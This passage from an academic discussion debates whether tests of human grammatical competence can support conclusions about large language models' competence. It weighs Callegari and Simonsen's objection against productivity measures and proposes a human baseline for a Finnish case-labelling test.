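Callegari and Simonsen (2026) raise a different objection in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*. They accept that people have grammatical competence but deny that tests of it transfer to machines. They argue that linguists designed these tests to reveal what people know, and that language models learn differently and have no competence in the human sense. Birds and airplanes both fly, but by different means, so similar output does not imply a similar process. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests that measure a model's performance, but reject using tests of human competence to draw conclusions about a model's competence.

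The Finnish test assumes that anyone who has a rule can also answer questions about it, and the objection to that assumption is strong. As *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) also argues, this does not always hold even for people.

The objection is much weaker against measuring productivity. Researchers can measure whether accuracy holds steady as nouns become rarer, or drops on look-alikes, without assuming that the model works as a person does. These are facts about performance, which Callegari and Simonsen accept that researchers can test. Researchers can also study the model's method without treating it as a person. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has learned a general method of addition with one that looks up memorised sums. Only the first can add numbers it has never seen, and it can do so even if its method is unlike any that people use. They call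 it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method must lack generality because it is not the human one.

Callegari and Simonsen's argument is stronger when the question is whether a model resembles people. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) defends explicit questions for that purpose, arguing that people answer them well and so provide a solid baseline. No such baseline exists yet for Finnish case labels, but a few dozen Finns could supply one by labelling a sample of the 2,000 words under the same conditions as the models.
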